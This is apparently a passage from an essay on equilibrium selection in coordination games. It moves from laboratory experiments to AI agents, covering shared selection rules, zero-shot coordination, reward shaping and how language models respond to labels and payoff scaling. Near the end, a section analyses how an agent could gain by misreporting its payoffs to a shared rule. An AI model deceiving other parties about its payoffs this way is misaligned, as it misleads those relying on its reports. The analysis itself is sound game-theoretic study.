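A is payoff-dominant in all sixteen games, but it was the majority choice in only seven. Risk dominance predicts choices better, but not perfectly. In one game where A is risk-dominant, 40 per cent chose it, compared with 50 per cent in a game where B is risk-dominant. Choices could also differ widely between groups playing the same game. In the game in the bottom right corner, more than 90 per cent chose A in one session and fewer than 20 per cent in another.

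This experiment does not test best-reply invariance, because no two of its sixteen games have the same best replies. It does rule out risk aversion as an explanation for the failure of both criteria. If subjects dislike risk, their basin for A is smaller than the one we calculate from money payoffs. In a second treatment, Dal Bó and colleagues therefore paid in chances to win $35, so that a subject with 60 points had a 60 per cent chance of winning. Anyone who maximises expected utility should then treat points as utilities, however much they dislike risk. By the last round, the two treatments did not differ significantly.

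The researchers had other subjects play just one of the games. When B against A paid 65 and A against B paid 20, these subjects came to choose A commonly with experience, even though B is risk-dominant. Among subjects who played all sixteen games, only 20 per cent chose A in this game by the last round. The payoffs were identical, so no selection rule that depends only on the game can explain the difference. In the first round, subjects also chose A more often when A had a larger basin in the neighbouring games on the screen. Harsanyi and Selten assume that expectations are endogenous, which excludes this kind of influence unless we treat all sixteen games as one larger game.

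Silva proposes a measure that combines the appeal of A's equilibrium payoff with the risk of leaving the equilibrium in which both play B. The measure predicts final choices better than the basin, the optimization premium or Dubois and colleagues' ratio. To calculate it, Silva first rescales the game so that the highest payoff is 1 and the lowest is 0. The measure therefore doesn't depend on scale, but it does vary with opponent-dependent terms, which fits what Dubois and colleagues found.

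Silva's data come from games without communication, chosen because risk and payoffs favour different actions. At least half the subjects chose A in the first round in 77 per cent of the sessions, but by the last round at least half were choosing B in 71 per cent of the sessions. In a broader survey of coordination experiments, Devetag and Andreas Ortmann conclude that failure to coordinate on the better equilibrium is the exception.

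### Promises and conventions

In 2000, Gary Charness tested Aumann's objection in a game to which it applies. One player sent the other a message about what the sender would do. Pairs usually reached the better equilibrium when the sender wrote the message before choosing an action. They reached it less often when the sender had to choose first, which is the situation Aumann's argument describes.

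In 2001, Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton compared the effect of communication in different games. In one, a player who chose B received the same payoff whatever the other did, so had no reason to mislead them. In another, a player who chose B did better if the other chose A, as in G. Communication was less effective in the second game, as Aumann's argument suggests. However, A was also riskier in that game, since a player had to be 87.5 per cent sure that the other would choose A to prefer it, compared with 80 per cent in the first. Comparing games that have the same best replies without communication would show more clearly how much of the difference was due to the content of the promises.

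People can also learn to expect payoff dominance by playing many different games. Frederick Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio showed this in 2000 with a series of 75 similar stag hunts. They varied the payoffs and the position of the equilibria in the table, so subjects couldn't rely on repeating the same action. If a group settled on a convention, it was to play the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Such a convention is closer to a selection rule than to a settled action in a fixed game, because people must be able to apply it to games they haven't yet seen.

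*Coordination and Transfer* (Cooper and Van Huyck, 2017) replicated this result. The project began with a bet on whether groups that learned payoff dominance in stag hunts would follow it in a game where each of eight players does best to match the lowest number chosen. Van Huyck thought they would, but play quickly collapsed to the safe equilibrium. The eight-player game is a severe test of a convention because each player has to rely on all seven others to follow it. If each person independently has an 80 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all seven do is only 21 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the one other player in a stag hunt.

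Cooper and Van Huyck then tried an easier test. Groups of eight first played the series of stag hunts, then games in which each player chose a number from 1 to 7 and did best by matching a particular one of the others' ranked choices, such as the second lowest or the middle one. The position to match changed from game to game, and everyone did better if the whole group chose higher numbers. Subjects who had played the stag hunts chose higher numbers than those who hadn't, especially if their group had settled on payoff dominance. Subjects' first choices in the stag hunts predicted little, so they seem to have learned the principle during the experiment. Such a principle doesn't always carry over to new games, and Cooper and Van Huyck cite an experiment by John Duffy and Dietmar Fehr in which it didn't.

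### What choices can show about rationality

Harsanyi and Selten proposed requirements for rational players, and people might violate those requirements without casting doubt on them. In 2012, for example, Nick Feltovich, Atsushi Iwasaki and Sobei Oda had subjects play stag hunts that differed only by a constant added to every payoff. Subjects tended to avoid an action that was certain to lose money, so the constant affected their choices. Most theorists would say that the subjects weren't treating money as utility or were making a mistake. Few would conclude that a selection rule should depend on where we put the zero of a utility scale. A defender of best-reply invariance can explain the results of the experiments with opponent-dependent terms in the same way.

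People may also depart from existing theories in ways largely unrelated to either requirement. For *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected over 90,000 decisions from people playing more than 2,400 two-player games. A neural network trained on these choices predicted them better than the leading theories of strategic behaviour did.

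Laboratory games also differ from the game in the theory. In a group of eight that plays 75 rounds, any two people meet about eleven times. Even if they can't recognise each other, what they do now may affect how the group plays later, so the whole experiment is a repeated game with many equilibria. In the first round, which comes closest to a single game between strangers, Battalio and his colleagues found no significant difference between their three games. The large differences came later, when subjects could use their experience of the group to predict what others would do.

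How people behave bears more directly on rationality when a rational player has to predict what others will do. By the last round of Kendall's first game, half the subjects were choosing A. Against a random member of that population, A is worth 7 on average and B is worth 8. In the second game, 88 per cent were choosing A, so A was worth about 74 and B about 66. A selfish player who knew these frequencies should therefore choose B in the first game and A in the second. The extra payment of 70 doesn't directly give this player a reason to choose A, but it is evidence that others will.

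Harsanyi and Selten's players can't use such evidence, because they know only the game and that everyone in it is rational. They could treat the payment as a sign of what others will do only if rational players would respond to it. We can't determine whether rational players would respond without already knowing whether the correct selection rule is best-reply invariant.

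## Which invariances AI agents could demand of a shared rule

Suppose several companies build AI agents that will meet in games with more than one equilibrium and have to choose without talking. The companies agree on a selection rule and build it into every agent. That would be enough for Harsanyi and Selten's players to coordinate, because they all know the game. AI agents have to work out the payoffs from their instructions and observations, and two agents may arrive at different payoffs. Each agent then applies the shared rule to its own model of the game and plays its part of the equilibrium the rule selects for that model.

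An invariance lets AI agents coordinate despite some disagreement about which game they are playing. If the shared rule gives two games the same solution, an agent that models the situation as one of them will coordinate with an agent that models it as the other.

### One rule applied to two models

Suppose agent 1 models the stag hunt G, while agent 2 believes that a sponsor will pay each player 3 if the other plays B, and so models G′. Under payoff dominance, agent 1 plays A and agent 2 plays B. If there is no sponsor, agent 1 gets 0 and agent 2 gets 3. Risk dominance selects B in both models, so both agents play B and get 2 each, or 5 each if the sponsor pays.

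In the second case, the agents disagree only about what a hunter gets by hunting hares while the other hunts the stag. Agent 1 thinks it is 3, as in G, and agent 2 thinks it is 1. In agent 2's model, a hunter loses 3 by leaving the equilibrium at A and 2 by leaving the one at B, so A is risk-dominant. B is risk-dominant in G, so under risk dominance agent 1 plays B and agent 2 plays A. Payoff dominance selects A in both models, because each hunter gets 4 if both play A and 2 if both play B, regardless of the payoffs when their choices differ.

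The safer rule depends on what the agents are likely to get wrong. An agent has a reason to learn what it would lose by switching actions, but less reason to learn how much it gains from the other's behaviour, which it can't affect. This favours risk dominance. But agents that usually coordinate will often see the equilibrium payoffs and rarely see the payoffs from a mismatch, which favours payoff dominance.

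The size of the errors matters too. Suppose every payoff in each agent's model of G may be wrong by up to δ. The agents still coordinate under payoff dominance if δ is below 1/2, and under risk dominance if δ is below 1/4. But if we subtract 1.9 from each hunter's payoff whenever the other plays A, both playing A is worth 2.1 to each, barely more than the 2 from both playing B. The limit on δ then falls to 1/20 for payoff dominance but stays at 1/4 for risk dominance.

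No selection rule can tolerate all small errors. In the earlier family of games, both playing B pays x, A is dominant below x = 0, and B is dominant above x = 3. Payoff dominance switches from A to B at x = 3 and risk dominance at x = 3/2, and agents whose estimates of x fall on opposite sides of the switch will choose different actions. Selecting the mixed equilibrium between 0 and 3 doesn't help, because it is close to B just above 0 and close to A just below 3, so the rule would jump at both ends.

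Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* that a common kind of solver has similar jumps in zero-sum games, where it can return very different equilibria for two games with almost identical payoffs. They also prove that an equilibrium of one such game is nearly an equilibrium of the other, so the players lose little from the jumps. In G, however, a hunter who plays A loses everything in a mismatch.

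An agent that knows others may model the game differently must also decide whether to follow the rule. Suppose agent 1 models the game as G, both agents use payoff dominance, and agent 1 assigns probability q to agent 2 modeling it as G′. Then A is agent 1's best reply only if q is below 1/3. In the second case, if agent 1 uses risk dominance, it should follow that rule as long as the probability that agent 2 has the other model is below 2/3.

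### Four combinations of requirements

The companies must also decide which requirements to impose together. The table lists four combinations that earlier sections showed to be coherent, and what each recommends in G.

| Requirements | What satisfies them | Choice in G | What they give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore names and units; depend only on best replies | Risk dominance, in two-by-two games with two strict equilibria | B | The equilibrium that is better for everyone |
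| Ignore names and units; agree with the solutions of subgames; apply payoff dominance only within parts that can't be divided further | Harsanyi and Selten's theory | A | Best-reply invariance, independence from duplicate strategies, and sometimes an equilibrium that is better for everyone in the whole game |
| Ignore duplicate strategies; respect backward induction | Stable sets of equilibria | A and B both remain | A unique answer |
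| Remain consistent when any group's choices are fixed; solve every game; maximise in one-player games | All Nash equilibria | All three equilibria remain | Any selection at all |

Only the first two can determine what agents that meet once should do in G. The others could still be useful for checking a convention the companies have chosen for some other reason.

Giving up independence from duplicates is riskier for separately built agents than it was for Harsanyi and Selten's players. One developer might list "take the payment with probability 3/4, otherwise go to the concert" as an action, while another leaves the agent to mix its actions itself. That difference changed Harsanyi and Selten's solution in the earlier example, so agents using their theory need to agree on the list of actions as well as the payoffs. Companies that accept several solutions can avoid this problem by requiring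 Mertens's ordinality. *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (2025) notes that ordinality also implies a form of best-reply invariance.

All four combinations assume that payoffs are utilities, but a company may give its agent payoffs in dollars. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025) shows that ignoring terms that depend only on the opponent's action then amounts to assuming that players are indifferent to risk. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to do X or Y. One action pays you $2 against X and nothing against Y, and another pays $1 either way. If you dislike risk, you prefer the certain dollar. Subtracting $1 from both actions' payoffs whenever the opponent does X leaves the first paying $1 only against X and the second paying $1 only against Y. Both now give you an even chance of $1, so you should be indifferent. If the subtraction can't affect your choice, you must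 have been indifferent before it too.

Not all current language models are risk-neutral. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 had a risk premium of about 5 per cent at the lowest stakes and roughly 15 per cent at $10 million. GPT 5.6 Sol was neutral at $10, but its premium reached about 8 per cent as the stakes rose. Two smaller open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to neutral throughout. Agents built on these models would have to convert dollars into utilities before applying a rule from the table, and would need to know one another's attitudes to risk.

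### Coordinating without shared names

AI researchers have worked mainly on invariance to names. Many game-playing systems learn by self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. In the colour game from an earlier section, players each get 10 for matching on red and 12 for matching on yellow, blue or green. One training run might settle on yellow and another on blue. Each agent would then get 12 with its own copies but nothing with the other agent.

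Hu and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, train an agent to do well with a partner whose labels are shuffled by a randomly chosen symmetry of the game. An agent that always names yellow then matches a third of the time and earns an average of 4, so it learns to name red. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, agents trained this way coordinated better with AI systems they hadn't trained with, and could also play with people. The method assumes the game's symmetries are already known.

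Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, formalised the problem and found that shuffling labels doesn't fully solve it, because several incompatible strategies can do equally well. Suppose matching on red or on blue has a payoff of 10, and a third colour has a payoff of 1 against red and 0 in any other combination. The third colour breaks the symmetry between red and blue, but matching on either still yields 10, so two agents can go through the same training and choose differently.

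Treutlein and colleagues proved that adding a tie-breaking rule solves the problem as they had defined it. They didn't consider this a success, because their research aimed to avoid arbitrary conventions. An arbitrary tie-break matters less for companies that can agree on a selection rule, as long as every agent calculates the tie-break from the payoffs, not the labels.

Finding a game's symmetries may be difficult. Tewolde and colleagues prove that it is in general as hard as finding the symmetries of a graph, a network of points and lines. It becomes tractable if only the players can be rearranged, or only the actions of a single player. Even when the symmetries are known, finding an equilibrium that respects them can take more work than finding any equilibrium. If all players have the same payoffs, the best cell in the table is always an equilibrium and is easy to find, but requiring symmetry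 can rule out that cell and leave a problem as hard as those that gradient descent solves. In two-player zero-sum games, a fast method finds an equilibrium that respects every symmetry without first identifying the symmetries.

Some neural networks that calculate equilibria have this invariance built in, so reordering the rows of the payoff table reorders the network's answer in the same way. Marris and colleagues built a solver of this kind in *Turbocharging Solution Concepts* (2022), and *NfgTransformer* (2024) describes a successor that came closer to exact equilibria across a range of game sizes. A network of this kind that also treats the two players alike can't return either strict equilibrium of the Battle of the Sexes. *Are Equivariant Equilibrium Approximators Beneficial?* (2023) points out that researchers had adopted such designs with little theoretical analysis of whether they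 help.

Other work simplifies the game before solving it. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) represents games in a way that ignores payoff changes that don't affect the equilibria. G and G′ have the same representation, so an agent that receives only this representation can't apply payoff dominance. The paper also groups all two-by-two games into 15 classes by their best responses. A game's class doesn't specify a threshold that varies continuously, such as the 2/3 in G, so an agent that knew only the class of a stag hunt couldn't use risk dominance either.

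In *Strategy, Not Payoffs*, Caiata, Pulyassary and colleagues (2026) tested whether such representations predict what language models learn. They trained 49 small models on each of 15 games, then measured how training on one game changed play in another. Representations from earlier work predicted the effect for new pairs of familiar games, but not for games left out of the analysis. A simpler representation, using only how mixed the equilibrium is and how often the best reply changes with the opponent's action, predicted the effect in both cases.

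Both of these features are the same in G and G′, but this is weak evidence for best-reply invariance. Where a game had several equilibria, Caiata and colleagues trained the models to play the mixed one, which is also the same in G and G′. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the models would prefer different strict equilibria in the two games.

At least one evaluation method already uses a selection rule. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a rating system based on the equilibrium of a game, and analyses an example with 128 mixed equilibria. To select one, the system starts with players who choose almost at random and gradually makes them more accurate. In tests, this procedure led to risk-dominant equilibria.

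### Training that changes the equilibrium learned

Developers of learning agents often add bonuses to the reward to speed up training. In potential-based reward shaping, the designer assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s of the environment, and an agent that moves from s to s′ receives an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. Suppose hunters gain a point for every step towards the forest and lose one for every step back, and the trainer takes back any remaining points when the hunt ends. Without discounting, the bonuses then add up to zero however the hunters move.

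*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) credits Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko with proving in 2011 that such bonuses don't change the Nash equilibria when several agents learn together. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) adds a converse, that any other bonus based on states changes the equilibria of some game. But Devlin and Kudenko found that the bonuses can change which equilibrium the agents learn. Hunters who get points for approaching the forest will meet there more often early in training, so they are more likely to discover that hunting the stag together yields a payoff of 4.

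*SAT-MARL* (2020) notes that reward shaping can improve or worsen performance. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the guarantee to bonuses that change during training, but its theorem doesn't describe the path that learning takes, so it doesn't settle which equilibrium agents will learn. Two companies can therefore train agents on the same game with provably harmless bonuses and still produce agents that fail to coordinate with each other.

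*ARMS* (2026) allows larger changes to the reward. In deterministic environments, it preserves equilibria as long as each agent's ranking of the possible courses of events stays the same. This condition is too weak to preserve which equilibrium risk dominance selects. Squaring the payoffs in G keeps their order and both strict equilibria, but a hunter then needs less confidence that the other will play A in order to play A, and the drop is large enough to make A risk-dominant.

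An agent's attitude to risk during training can have a similar effect. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) studies populations that learn with occasional errors, much like the earlier hunters who sometimes switched at random. If the learners seek risk strongly enough, they spend most of their time in the payoff-dominant equilibrium. If they avoid risk strongly enough, they settle on the equilibrium with the better worst-case payoff. In G, that equilibrium is hunting hares.

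### Do language models ignore what the rules ignore?

Language models' choices often depend on what the actions are called. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports an experiment in which the actions were first labeled A and B, and the labels were then swapped or replaced with Z and Y. The models tended to choose by letter rather than by position in the list. This bias largely disappeared when the prompt stated the model's beliefs about the opponent's strategy.

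Names can also help models coordinate. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions where the aim was to match another player's answer. They asked each question 90 times, with the answers in three different orders. In one set of questions, the models did about as well as people who were trying to coordinate, and in another they did clearly worse. More reasoning didn't help GPT-oss-120B, which often wrote a long argument and then chose the first answer in a randomly ordered list. That strategy fails if the other player sees a different order. But every match was equally good in these games, so agents that ignored names would have had to choose at random.

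The story around a game can matter as much as the labels. In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an older experiment using approximate rates read off its published charts. In a stag hunt, GPT-4 cooperated about 82 per cent of the time when the setting was a business meeting and almost always when it was a conversation between friends. For LLaMa-2, the rates were 57 and 100 per cent. These models are several generations old. A model may also assume that friends care about each other's payoffs, in which case the two settings are different games.

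*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games with randomised labels. The models' coordination rates were fairly similar, between 0.62 and 0.85, while their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. Randomising the labels keeps them from biasing the averages, but it doesn't show whether a model makes the same choice under different labels. The coordination rates also combine stag hunts with games such as the Battle of the Sexes, and two models could coordinate equally often on different equilibria.

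The most direct evidence on rescaling comes from a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied all payoffs by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. Each of five models played 2,000 ten-round games against itself, in five languages. The table shows the lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales.

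| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

The differences were statistically significant for every model, and the curves often moved in opposite directions. The largest changes were at the low end, where many payoffs were fractions, so the models may have been responding partly to how the numbers were written. Whatever the cause, two agents might behave differently if one measured the same payoffs in cents and the other in dollars.

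Training can reduce this sensitivity. Nie and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on small zero-sum games. Afterwards, its answers barely changed when they reordered the actions or shifted or rescaled the payoffs. Before training, it had solved only 34 per cent of two-by-two games without familiar names. But zero-sum games have no selection problem, so this doesn't show that a model can learn to select equilibria consistently.

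Nobody appears to have tested whether language models make the same choice in two coordination games that differ only by a payoff term that depends solely on the opponent's action. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) calls such games strategically equivalent, but analyses them mathematically. A simple test would present G and G′ to a model in separate conversations, with randomised labels and no feedback. A model that chose A in G and B in G′ would be following payoff dominance, and one that chose B in both would be following risk dominance. The prompt would have to say that the payoffs include everything the player cares about, because a model that gave even slight weight to the opponent's payoff could otherwise have different best replies in the two games.

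*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) provides some evidence about which criterion models follow. Each of two agents can either answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35 or incur a cost to discover a hazard facing the other agent and warn it. An agent that avoids its hazard earns 0.15, and both earn another 0.5 if both avoid theirs. At a cost of 0.1, each agent gets 0.55 if both warn and 0.35 if neither does. If only one warns, it gets −0.1 and the other gets 0.5. This is a stag hunt in which warning has the higher expected reward only if the other agent is more than 90 per cent likely to warn.

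Both agents paying is no longer an equilibrium once the cost exceeds 0.15, but it still leaves both better off than neither paying until the cost reaches 0.3. GPT-5.6 Sol paid 99 per cent of the time at 0.15 and 70 per cent at 0.3. Claude Opus 4.8 still paid 46 per cent of the time at 0.3. Both models seem to have compared what the pair would get from each joint course of action, as team reasoners do. They may also have taken the pair's average score as their own aim. In that case, both paying and neither paying would be equilibria, and payoff dominance would switch from one to the other at exactly 0.3. Fable 5 paid only 6 per cent of the time at 0.15. If Sol and Fable behaved the same way when paired with each other, they would rarely coordinate.

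Sol responded accurately to its own incentives. When Malenfant fixed the partner's behaviour and varied Sol's share of the reward, Sol switched very close to the point where paying became worthwhile for it alone.

### Verifying the other agent's rule

Aumann objected that a promise to play A in G is uninformative, because a hunter would make it whatever they intended to do. Inspecting the other agent's program avoids this problem. If agent 1 can verify that agent 2's program will play A, it doesn't have to consider what agent 2 would like it to believe. But agent 1 does need to know that agent 2 will actually use this program to choose, and what model of the game agent 2 will give the program. A verified program that follows payoff dominance will still play B if its model is G′.

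Even with verification, the companies still have to choose which program to use. If each has to choose between payoff dominance and risk dominance without seeing the other's choice, they are playing G themselves. But verification makes conditional programs possible. For example, a program could play A if the other program is identical to it or always plays A in G, and otherwise play B. The table shows each row program's payoff in G against each column program.

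| | Payoff dominance | Risk dominance | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff dominance** | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| **Risk dominance** | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **Conditional** | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The conditional program never does worse than either of the others, and it does better than each against some opponent. A company therefore has a reason to use it without assuming that rational players follow payoff dominance. Both companies using risk dominance is still an equilibrium, since neither gains by changing alone, but neither would lose by switching to the conditional program.

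Agents may have only partial evidence about each other. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told language models how similar their co-player was, from 0 to 100 per cent. In a prisoner's dilemma, six of nine models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, while GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. In a stag hunt, the score made a difference mostly when it was low. They also cite a finding that cooperation depends more on whether agents expect to reason alike than on whether they are the same model.

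In one proposed type of equilibrium, an agent considering a change of strategy assumes that the other will make the same change with probability b. In G, an agent that expects both to play B gets 2 by staying or an expected 4b by changing to A, so both playing B is unstable when b is above 1/2. In G′, changing from A to B gives an expected 3(1 − b) + 5b = 3 + 2b, compared with 4 for staying, so both playing A is unstable when b is above 1/2. The agents therefore respond to the opponent-dependent term, because each treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. Whether this is rational is disputed, since changing one's own choice may not cause the other agent to change.

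Language models can exchange promises even without verification. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) let four small models send each other a sentence before each round of four games, including a stag hunt. Messages increased the share of rounds in which both players chose A by 26 to 30 percentage points across the games. But in this stag hunt, each player got 5 if both chose A and 1 if both chose B, while in a mismatch the player who chose A got 0 and the one who chose B got 3. A was therefore risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant, so the experiment didn't test whether promises can overcome the risk in a game like G. The cooperative action was also always labelled A, so a preference for that letter could have contributed.

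### Incentives to misreport payoffs

Companies could try to prevent disagreements by having each agent report its payoffs and applying the rule to the combined table. An agent might then misreport its payoffs, even if everyone can verify the rule.

If one of the two strict equilibria in a two-by-two game is better for both agents, payoff dominance gives them no reason to lie. An agent's best payoff against each action of the other agent is its payoff in the equilibrium containing that action, so the better equilibrium gives both agents their highest payoff in the game. Both therefore want the rule to select that equilibrium, which it does if they report honestly.

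Under risk dominance, an agent can gain by exaggerating what it would lose by leaving its preferred equilibrium. In G, agent 1 could claim to get −1, instead of 3, for hunting hares while the other hunts the stag. This raises its reported loss from leaving A from 1 to 5, so the product of the two agents' losses at A becomes 5, which exceeds the product of 4 at B. If agent 2 accepts the false report, both play A and get 4 each instead of 2. But agent 2 has no more reason to trust the report than to trust a promise to play A.

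Best-reply invariance removes one opportunity to lie. Risk dominance ignores payoff terms that depend only on the opponent's action, so agents don't need to report them and can't gain by misreporting them. A rule that uses payoff dominance needs this information. An outsider could also move hunters who follow such a rule from the stag to hares by offering each slightly more than 2 whenever the other plays B (hares). Under risk dominance, an outsider could move them from hares to the stag by threatening a fine of 2 for hunting hares alone. Both would then play A (the stag), so neither would pay the fine.

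When the agents prefer different equilibria, exaggeration can leave both worse off. In the Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 3 and 1, honest reports produce a tie, and each agent gets 3/4 from the mixed equilibrium. If one agent claims that its favourite place is worth 4, risk dominance selects that place. The other agent has the same incentive to exaggerate. If both claim the most that the system allows, ten times the value of the other place, the result is again a tie, but the rule now requires each agent to go to its favourite place with probability 10/11. If they follow it, they meet only about 17 per cent of the time and get an average of 0.33 each. Harsanyi and Selten's theory has the same problem, because it uses the same kind of comparison when neither equilibrium is better for both.
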